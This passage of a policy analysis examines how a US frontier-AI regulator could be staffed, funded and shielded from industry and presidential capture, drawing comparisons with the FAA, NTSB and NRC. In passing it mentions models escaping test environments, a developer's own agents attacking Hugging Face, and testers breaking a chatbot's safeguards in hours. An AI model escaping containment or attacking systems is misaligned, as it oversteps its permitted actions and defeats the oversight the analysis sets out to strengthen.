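| | Boeing's unit before the 2020 law | Boeing's unit now | IVO under the July FRONTIER Act | NRC resident inspector |
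|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | Boeing | Boeing, with FAA approval | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The NRC |
| Who pays? | Boeing | Boeing | Presumably the developer | The NRC, mostly from industry fees |
| Who supervises? | Boeing managers, under FAA oversight | Boeing managers, with FAA advisers | The IVO, under the Under Secretary's rules | The NRC |
| Who can dismiss? | Boeing | Boeing; the FAA can withdraw approval | The developer, unless the rules prevent it; the Under Secretary can revoke the license | The NRC |

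An IVO's staff would be better placed to withstand pressure than the staff of Boeing's unit in one important way, because their promotions would not depend on a manager responsible for releasing a model. But the IVO could still lose Birch's business, and a small IVO with one large client would find that threat very hard to resist.

Having the government assign evaluators, as in Trahan's November outline, would help only if Birch could not then get them replaced. The law should probably also protect individual evaluators from retaliation, since their own managers may want to keep a client happy.

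Independence would not have been enough in the MAX case, because an outside checker who received Boeing's documents would not have learned about the ten-second reaction. An IVO would have a legal right to whatever it reasonably needs, but it can't ask for a test result it doesn't know exists. The 2020 law addresses this by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information without being asked. An AI law could similarly require developers to hand over every test that suggests a catastrophic risk, including tests they consider flawed.

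The regulator also has to be able to take back the work it delegates. When the FAA stopped trusting Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates, its own inspectors could issue them instead. An AI office that only licensed IVOs would have no inspectors to take over if an IVO failed, and it would struggle to recognize the failure.

### An investigator that doesn't regulate

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and it has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. Congress separated them because an accident may be partly the regulator's fault, and an agency can't be trusted to investigate itself. The NTSB, which has about 400 staff, publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. The FAA must reply to each recommendation but can reject it.

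The board can still embarrass the FAA into acting. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board criticized the FAA's supervision of its own air traffic controllers. The FAA's 2027 budget cites those findings in a request for 63 more posts to oversee air traffic services.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Lieu's kill-switch bill creates a separate board to investigate incidents. Each sends incident reports to the department that would also act on them. If a model approved by an IVO caused a disaster, Commerce would have to judge its own decision to license that IVO. A separate board could judge that decision more freely. It would need the power to make a company preserve its logs and weights from the first hour, because the evidence would be on the company's own machines.

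Investigators of AI incidents would have one advantage over the NTSB, which can't fly a wrecked aircraft again. If the company has kept the weights and records, they can run the same model in a copy of the same environment hundreds of times and see how often it misbehaves. They could also learn from events that hurt nobody. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. Pilots might well say less if the reports went directly to the FAA, which can suspend their licenses, and an AI engineer who has seen a model escape its test environment may be similarly reluctant to tell the Commerce Department.

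## How many staff and how much money an AI regulator would need

Two small government bodies that already test frontier models are a better starting point for estimating an AI regulator's staff and budget than the NRC, which has about 2,800 posts, or the FAA, which has about 45,000. Most NRC and FAA staff do work that an AI regulator would never need to do.

### The bodies that test models now

In the United States, this is the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department center that examined Fable's safeguards in June. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the bills in Congress use the old name. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Cabinet Office.

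| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | Probably 30 to 45 | About 250 in August 2025 |
| Top of the normal pay scale | About $195,000 | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| Director | Acting | Interim |
| Power over companies | None | None |

News reports put the British budget at six or eight times the American one, and both figures are about right because they count different American funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) gave the higher figure, counting only the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counted a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years.

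The headcounts are less certain. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute at roughly 100, but the institute claims more than 100 technical staff alone, so the Star's figure probably leaves out non-technical staff. CAISI's size has to be inferred. Transformer reported that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assumes that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 of them.

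CAISI, a team of about 40, has also had trouble keeping senior staff. In April the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, stepped down after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, and the head of CAISI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

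The difference in size seems to affect the agencies' work. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none that CAISI had. CAISI may have found some that nobody published, since the administration stopped it from releasing its assessments in June. Even the British institute doesn't receive information about how companies train their models, which an agency that issued permits would need.

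### What Congress has offered

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the June draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 through 2029. It would also have let CAISI charge IVOs and large developers for the cost of its work, and spend the fees without needing Congress to appropriate them.

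This would have been a huge increase, but the draft also gave CAISI 27 duties, including licensing IVOs and drawing up a list of occupations that need AI training. The section that set up CAISI would have expired after three years, which could have made it harder to recruit engineers who already had permanent jobs.

The FRONTIER Act itself authorizes no money at all, which leaves only the registration fees. The U.S. House of Representatives text nevertheless requires the Under Secretary to:

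- review every incident report and every quarterly risk summary that a developer sends in;
- rule within 30 days when an attorney general complains that a company has blacked out too much of an assessment;
- review the rules for safety frameworks every year;
- report to Congress every year on the incidents.

Commerce would also have 14 days to answer a company's request to lift an emergency order. Congress could still fund the office through an ordinary spending bill. Commerce also has a fund for one-time expenses, which IFP says typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year, but the department can't rely on it to pay permanent staff.

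Obernolte's separate bill, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. He told a House hearing in July that the amount needed was "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrawn it, explaining that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer attributed the lower figure to a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

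The White House has requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wants CAISI to have more.

IFP has the most detailed public estimate of what CAISI should cost. It priced the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the center, at $26 million for a limited version and $84 million for one that could do them all. The larger figure includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, and $13.7 million to run the tests and keep track of new models. At IFP's rates for pay, overheads, contractors and computing, $84 million would support about 185 people, or roughly $450,000 each. IFP priced a laboratory that advises the government, so its total leaves out the cost of granting permits, inspecting companies and defending decisions in court.

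### What the states set up

The first versions of California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, would have created a Frontier Model Division funded partly by developers' fees. Legislators removed the division that August and gave its work to an existing state agency and a nine-member board, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, created no new regulator. Developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes.

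New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it, which solves the funding problem better than the FRONTIER Act does. But a state office that mainly collects documents and publishes reports can be quite small, so its budget would be a poor guide to the cost of judging whether a model is safe.

### Counting models and developers

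A permit agency's workload depends mostly on how many models it has to review. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations and between 103 and 306 will exceed the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025.

These are running totals, but a regulator deciding on permits needs to know how many new models arrive each year. Kumar and Manning expect the yearly number to keep growing if the threshold stays fixed. If 40% of the 148 came out in 2028, the agency would have about 60 to review that year. The workload would be much steadier if the threshold rose with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far.

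Recent releases suggest that even this could be too low. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the last two of which share one underlying model, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. At that pace, the two companies would produce about 16 models a year, as many as Kumar and Manning expected from all the leading developers combined. Some of these may be updates of earlier models rather than the results of new training runs. Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell, so an agency would need the power to require that information.

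The number of developers is easier to estimate. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September, and Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the EU's code of practice but not the Accord, bringing the total to nine. Some of these may not have a model above 10^26, and a few Chinese companies with American customers might. A law with that threshold would therefore probably cover between 6 and 15 developers. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more, including some well behind the frontier.

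### A worked estimate

The totals below are calculated from the following assumptions, not taken from an agency or published study. Several of the assumptions are guesses, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 6 | 15 |
| Models to review each year | 15 | 60 |
| Staff-weeks to review a model | 40 | 200 |
| IVO reports per developer each year | 2 | 4 |
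| Staff-weeks to check an IVO report | 4 | 20 |
| Staff-weeks to check a quarterly risk summary | 1 | 3 |
| Licensed IVOs | 3 | 8 |
| Officials supervising each IVO | 2 | 4 |
| Incident reports each year | 50 | 500 |
| Staff-weeks to investigate an incident | 1 | 4 |

A permit agency would need 14 full-time posts in the low case and 273 in the high case, if each employee works 44 weeks a year. The low case assumes 15 reviews a year at 40 staff-weeks each, or 600 staff-weeks in total. The high case assumes 60 reviews a year at 200 staff-weeks each, or 12,000 staff-weeks.

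Suppose Birch applies to release a new model and the agency has eight weeks to decide. A review of 40 staff-weeks would give the agency five people. They could read Birch's test results, repeat some of the tests and check its security, but they would mostly have to trust Birch's choice of tests. A review of 200 staff-weeks would give it 25 people, and separate teams could try to get the model to help with biological weapons, help with hacking, or escape.

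Even the larger review would be small compared with a nuclear reactor review, since the NRC spent more than 1,000 staff-weeks on NuScale's reactor before the company applied.

The British institute's testers got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, The Star reported. But an agency that had to certify that a model was safe might need the longer review, because it would have to keep looking after the first flaw, with no obvious point at which to stop.

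Every design also needs staff for fixed functions, however many cases arrive. In the table, a permit agency has two resident inspectors at each developer. All three designs have an emergency desk with two to four people on duty day and night, and keeping each position filled takes about five employees. The high figure for developing tests in the permit design comes from IFP's budget for that work, which would pay for 70 people, and the other two designs get half as many. The figures for lawyers and rule writers are guesses. There is one manager or support worker for every ten other staff in the low case and one for every six in the high case, a range that IFP took from comparable organizations.

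| Full-time posts | A permit for each model | Licensed private auditors | Incident reports and emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 14–273 | 8–63 | 1–45 |
| Rules and legal work | 10–30 | 8–20 | 5–15 |
| Developing tests | 20–70 | 10–35 | 10–35 |
| Resident inspectors | 12–30 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency desk | 10–20 | 10–20 | 10–20 |
| Managers and support | 7–71 | 4–23 | 3–19 |
| **Total** | **73–494** | **40–161** | **29–134** |
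| **Yearly cost at $450,000 a post** | **$33–222 million** | **$18–72 million** | **$13–60 million** |

The FRONTIER Act combines private auditors with incident reports and emergency orders. One office could do all three with the same lawyers, testers and emergency desk, and would need between 41 and 214 people and between $18 million and $96 million a year. Obernolte's guess of nearly $100 million is at the top of that range. The $20 million in his CAISI bill would barely cover the lowest estimate, and CAISI also has its present work to do.

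For the permit agency, the biggest uncertainty is how much staff time it takes to review one model. Starting from the low case, raising that figure from 40 weeks to 200 adds about 55 posts, before support staff, while raising the number of models from 15 to 60 adds 41. The high case is much higher because it raises both figures, which are multiplied together. A legislature can limit the number of reviews by moving the threshold, but it can't decide how much testing is enough to show that a model is safe. Until researchers know that, any budget for a permit agency is partly a decision about how thorough the reviews will be.

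The staff and money needed for incident reporting depend mostly on the number of incidents. Nobody knows how many there will be, because companies have only just begun to look for them seriously. A broad definition of loss of control could easily produce more than 500 reports a year, most of them trivial.

### What a headcount leaves out

Funding a post doesn't guarantee finding someone qualified to fill it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The British institute pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, and The Star reported that many had given up pay packages worth millions of dollars. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was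 heading for $900 billion.

An agency with 494 posts can't count on finding hundreds of people like Hogarth. It would probably fill its technical posts more slowly than its legal and administrative ones. In its first years, it might have enough lawyers to defend its decisions in court before it has enough technical staff to make those decisions well.

Security clearances slow hiring further. Staff who test whether a model can help with biological weapons may need classified details of how such weapons work. A top-secret clearance commonly takes six months or more, and a foreign citizen normally can't get one. An American leads the British institute's testers, so Britain has been more flexible about nationality than an American agency could easily be.

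A regulator would need far less computing power than a developer, because questioning a model takes far less than training one. IFP sets aside 8% of pay and overheads for computing, or about $5.7 million in its larger budget. At $2 per chip-hour, that would keep about 325 chips running all year, compared with 30,000 in the hypothetical training run. Tests that let a model work on a task for days would cost more. The British institute has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, and Congress could arrange something similar with the national laboratories.

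Private auditors reduce the government's headcount more than they reduce the demand for experts. If each developer's IVO needed 10 to 30 specialists, 6 to 15 developers would require 60 to 450 specialists in total. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects IVOs to attract former engineers from AI companies and experts from the world's AI safety institutes. An IVO can pay its staff as much as its clients' fees allow, so it should recruit more easily than Commerce. But some of its recruits would come from CAISI and the British institute, which would leave the government with fewer people who can tell a good IVO from a bad one.

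As King points out, the yearly audits for large developers are much lighter work. People with ordinary auditing experience could therefore do them, leaving the specialists for the IVOs.

### Whether the government can do it at all

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that extra money would be enough. They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that advocates of each had paid too little attention to whether a government could carry it out. A licensing agency needs technical standards, but researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model is safe or trustworthy. It also needs experts whom the government has for years failed to recruit. Stanford's AI Index found that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America went into government in 2021.

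Guha and colleagues also argue that a vague mandate tends to grow. An agency set up to prevent catastrophes may become responsible for bias, privacy and accuracy too, and these goals can conflict. CAISI's 27 duties in the June draft are an example. They are more supportive of reporting harmful incidents, because a government can learn from the reports what to regulate. The worked estimate somewhat supports this preference, since incident reporting is the cheapest of the three designs.

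One reply from defenders of a new agency is to exempt it from normal pay limits. The June draft would have let Commerce pay CAISI's experts up to the Vice President's official salary, about $290,000 in 2025, and removed a limit of 15 on certain expert appointments at NIST. This would help recruit engineers from universities and ordinary technology companies, but $290,000 is still far less than a leading AI company pays. The obstacle to paying more is political, since the sums are small. Giving 50 senior experts another $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, or about 7% of the budget of the largest agency in the estimate.

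User fees could cover the whole cost. In the high case, a permit agency would spend $222 million on 60 models, or $3.7 million per model, less than the FDA charges for a new drug application. Developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could afford that fee, but fees can't shorten the hiring process.

A regulator could also borrow experts. Kratsios wants them to serve "tours of duty", and IFP suggests temporary assignments from universities and other agencies, though it thinks these would not be enough even for its limited version of CAISI. A two-year tour is much less useful if the expert spends the first six months waiting for a clearance. A borrowed expert who plans to return to an AI company may also hesitate to refuse that company a permit.

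Regulators could also use AI for some of the work. The British testers already use an algorithm to send a model thousands of questions. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test was faulty, and another model could do much of that reading. If this halved the time for a review in the high case, it would save about 136 posts. But the model doing the reading would probably come from one of the companies under review, and could miss the same things as the model it was checking. The agency would have to use models from more than one company and have people recheck a sample of the results.

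Britain has already done much of this, which is the best evidence against Guha and colleagues' pessimism. Its institute grew from nothing to about 250 people in less than two years, with special pay, freedom to hire foreigners and the Prime Minister's support. At the same pace, an American agency could reach the 73 people in the low case for permits in about six months, but would need about three and a half years to reach 494. If Congress required permits from the first year, the agency would have to choose between quick, shallow reviews and a long queue.

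## Whether the regulated companies would capture the regulator

An AI regulator would oversee perhaps 6 to 15 developers. These companies would know more about frontier models than the regulator's staff and could offer those staff several times their pay. Many opponents of licensing conclude that the developers would end up controlling the regulator.

### What counts as capture

The classic account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries often want regulation because a government can keep out their competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States. It had not let in any new major airline since Congress created it in 1938.

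Stigler's explanation was that a few companies have much more reason to follow regulation closely than millions of voters do. For example, if a rule costs 100 million passengers a dollar each and gives the money to ten airlines, each airline gains $10 million. The airlines will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any passenger will spend an afternoon fighting it.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars diagnosed capture too easily. An industry can like a rule that also benefits the public, so its approval is weak evidence of capture. They wanted evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry had deliberately acted to bring this about. They also noted that an industry can capture a regulator to weaken its rules as well as to keep out rivals.

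A captured AI agency could therefore make permits too hard for newcomers to get, or too easy for Birch, the imaginary developer with $15 billion in revenue. Companies could bring about either result by four routes:

- **Lobbying over the statute.** A company that gets a definition changed in Congress doesn't have to persuade the agency later.
- **Information.** Officials who don't understand a technology ask the people who do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise are not disinterested.
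- **Jobs.** Officials may go easy on a future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted about 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them.
- **Funding.** An agency that lives on fees may be reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

None of these requires a bribe. Boeing kept the FAA from understanding the 737 MAX mainly by controlling what its officials saw.

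### The charge against licensing

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, made the best-known version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed an old comparison with Baptists, who supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who supported them because they sold illegal alcohol. Andreessen thought some people sincerely feared AI, but some chief executives were bootleggers who wanted a cartel of government-approved suppliers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the licensing proposals of 2023 on similar grounds.

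David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The accusation came up again in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss slowing down together.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. He warned that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller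 developer Cohere, also criticized the plan. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, which counts against the view that the leading developers are planning a cartel.

Ferguson worries that regulation might create a serious barrier to competition, which he doesn't think the market has yet. In August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He would rather use existing law, and has suggested that developers should be liable for harm done by their agents (The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*).

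People who expect regulation to keep rivals out usually point to the fixed costs of compliance. The opinion column *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (Townhall, 2026) argued that OpenAI can fill a building with lawyers but "three guys in a garage cannot". If compliance cost every company $10 million a year, Birch would spend 0.2% of its average yearly revenue on it, and Alder, the developer that earned $300 million in three years, would spend 10%.

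Defenders of regulation reply that most proposals exempt small developers, and that a frontier developer can easily afford a review. This is a good answer to the argument about cost, but it doesn't address delay. An established company like Birch can sell its old model while it waits for a permit, whereas a newcomer with only one model earns nothing until the agency decides.

It also doesn't address the regulator's discretion. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept airlines out by refusing them permission, not by charging high fees. The capture objection therefore applies much more strongly to the CAIP draft, which set no passing score for a permit, than to registration or a yearly audit.

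### What the companies asked for and what they opposed

If the leading developers wanted licensing to keep out competitors, they should have supported it consistently. Most of them did not.

| | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A licensing agency (2023); mandatory national rules (2026) | SB 1047 in California (2024); approval before release (2025) |
| Anthropic | SB 53 in California (2025); its own federal bill (2026) | The first versions of SB 1047 (2024); a ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) |
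| Google | Oversight by existing agencies (2023) | A new AI agency (2023); SB 1047 (2024) |
| Meta | Voluntary commitments (2023) | SB 1047 (2024); the EU's code of practice (2025) |

OpenAI changed its position the most. In 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress to require licenses, but TIME reported that same year that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". On September 9, 2026, Reuters reported that the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

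One explanation is that OpenAI supports regulation while it is distant and vague but opposes actual bills. Another is that its view of the risk changed, especially after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By then it also had a commercial reason to want national rules, since it was likely to face regulation anyway and one set of rules is cheaper to follow than many. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

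Anthropic's record does not clearly support either side. In July 2024 it asked California legislators to remove SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division and most of the state's power to act before a disaster. The legislators made many of these changes, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed SB 53. Anthropic has supported binding rules more than its competitors have, but the rules it supported were usually weaker than some legislators wanted. Its October 2026 draft bill continues this pattern.

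Google and Meta are evidence against the simplest version of Andreessen's charge. Both were incumbents that could easily have paid for licenses, yet Google opposed a new agency and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Meta had its own reason to object, because it published its models' weights and a licensing law might have prevented that.

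The companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024, though that covers every issue it lobbies on.

The election money is much larger. The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with over $100 million from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It named Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, and Meta put tens of millions of dollars into groups of its own. Money from the technology industry has gone to both sides, but mostly to candidates who want fewer rules.

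Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), the best-known study of capture in American AI policy. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others.

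| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or steering which problems get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to impressive people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers show what the experts noticed, not how much each channel changed policy. Lobbying a legislature is easier to see than deciding which test results to leave out of a report, so the ranking may understate the importance of information as a channel. With only 17 interviews, the choice of experts could also have affected the results.

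The record so far gives more reason to expect weak rules than a cartel, but the United States has never had an AI licensing agency. The airlines Stigler wrote about had more than 30 years to learn how to use their regulator, and AI companies that oppose licensing today might defend it once they had licenses.

### How technology executives changed the 2026 executive order

Trump's order on AI security is the clearest recent case of industry objections followed by weaker government action. The White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office in May 2026 to watch him sign an earlier draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump called off the ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sacks and others. Sacks, who had left his White House post, reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".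 Trump said publicly that he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

The draft order would have let developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners got it. The order Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days. Sacks called the revisions "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying a release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also said participants in discussions had agreed that the order would cover only models with a big jump in hacking ability. The order gave developers a lot of influence over which models qualified.

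Industry pressure doesn't explain everything in the order, though. As Lennett pointed out, the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, and testing was voluntary in both versions.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent and action is good. The executives wanted a lighter order, campaigned for one, and got it within two weeks. The evidence that the public lost something is weaker. The cut from 90 days to 30 probably reduced safety, since testers who find a serious flaw on day 25 now have little time to study it. But a longer wait would also have kept a model useful for defense away from hospitals and banks. Nobody has shown that the government's testers need 90 days, and a critic who calls the cut capture should first explain what they would have done with the other 60.

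Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture seven months before he took part in this campaign. His case shows how easily one person can move between government and industry, and why a definition of capture should include attempts to weaken rules.

### Control by the President

Apart from the danger of capture by the industry, a President could use a licensing agency to reward friends and punish critics. The export order against Anthropic in June made this easier to imagine. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop he would watch for officials using the testing program to make companies change their products for partisan reasons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about arbitrary punishment. Thierer told Lennett's readers to expect officials to extend their influence from security to content.

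Congress traditionally dealt with this danger by giving power to a commission whose members served fixed terms. The President could remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Congress set up the FTC this way, and the NRC has a similar structure.

The Supreme Court ended this arrangement for the FTC on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a six-to-three decision on Trump's dismissal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, so the President must be able to remove the officials who use it. Under the ruling, executive power includes writing binding regulations, judging cases inside the agency and suing on the government's behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*,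 the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners.

An AI commission that granted permits, wrote rules and fined developers would almost certainly be using executive power. The President could therefore probably dismiss its members at any time, even if Congress called it independent, as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley did in their 2023 framework. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

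The ruling matters less for the FRONTIER Act, which gives its powers to Commerce Department officials whom the President could have dismissed anyway. It could still affect their staff, because the Court didn't decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal, and the three dissenting justices asked what the reasoning would mean for civil servants. Without that protection, an inspector might be dismissed for reporting that a company the President favors has lost control of a model.

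Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for a decision, or votes from both parties. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four present to act. If the President fires the two members from the other party, the remaining three cannot act.

Whether that protects the public depends on what happens when the commission is paralyzed. If developers need a permit, nobody can get one, and the President has to restore the commission or accept a halt. If they don't, they can go on releasing models while nobody has the power to issue orders. Such paralysis has happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which lacked enough members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of them in January.

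*Slaughter* may also make industry capture easier, because a company that can persuade the President no longer has to persuade a majority of commissioners. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, doubted that the agency could seriously investigate AI executives who were "having private lunches with the president", according to WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). Khan is a critic of the administration, but a commissioner whom the President can fire at any time has a reason to avoid antagonizing executives who meet with him.

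### Fees that companies cannot withhold

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) shows how fees can corrupt a regulator. It supervised American savings banks and was funded by their fees, but a bank could switch regulators by changing its legal form. Washington Mutual paid 12% to 15% of the OTS's fees, and the OTS director called the bank "my largest constituent". Examiners repeatedly found serious problems with the bank's mortgages, but their superiors did little about them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the OTS.

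An AI regulator would depend about as much on the companies that fund it. If 6 to 15 developers shared the cost equally, each would provide between 7% and 17% of the money. A statute should therefore require every developer to pay regardless of what the agency decides about its models, and leave developers no other regulator to switch to. The NRC's yearly fees work roughly like this, because a reactor owner can't switch to another regulator.

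The formula also shouldn't expire. The FDA's drug fees need renewal every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal, which gives drug companies a regular chance to bargain for faster reviews.

Secure fees give a regulator less protection against a hostile President. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to ask for the next payment.

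### Auditors assigned by the government

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

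For about half the factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

This evidence strongly supports Trahan's plan to have the government assign evaluators to AI developers. But the researchers changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not explain the improvement. They could also check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. An AI regulator could repeat an evaluator's tests on a model, but it would have a harder time checking the evaluator's judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable.

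### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period stops officials from taking certain jobs for some time after they leave government. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied American federal employees who became subject to such restrictions when their salaries passed a threshold. An unusually large number stayed just below it, apparently giving up pay so that they could choose from more jobs later.

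The prospect of a private job doesn't always make officials lenient, however. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show future employers their skill by winning. An engineer who reviews Birch's model, though, may impress Birch more by approving it.

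A better rule than the CAIP draft's three-year limits might make departing engineers wait one year, with pay, before joining a company whose models they had reviewed. Even at $400,000 per engineer, 20 departures a year would cost $8 million.

### Published reasons

Companies often give an incomplete account when a regulator rejects their applications. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 letters in which the FDA declined to approve a drug with the companies' announcements. In 11 cases the company made no announcement, and in another 13 its announcement gave none of the FDA's reasons. The FDA began publishing many of these letters in 2025.

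If an AI regulator published the reasons for its decisions, outsiders could compare how it treated a large developer and a small one, or a President's ally and a critic. It should explain approvals as well as refusals, since a captured agency may never refuse the company it favors. But a skilled lawyer can write respectable reasons for a bad decision, so publication works best if outsiders can also challenge the evidence.

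### Rights for outside groups

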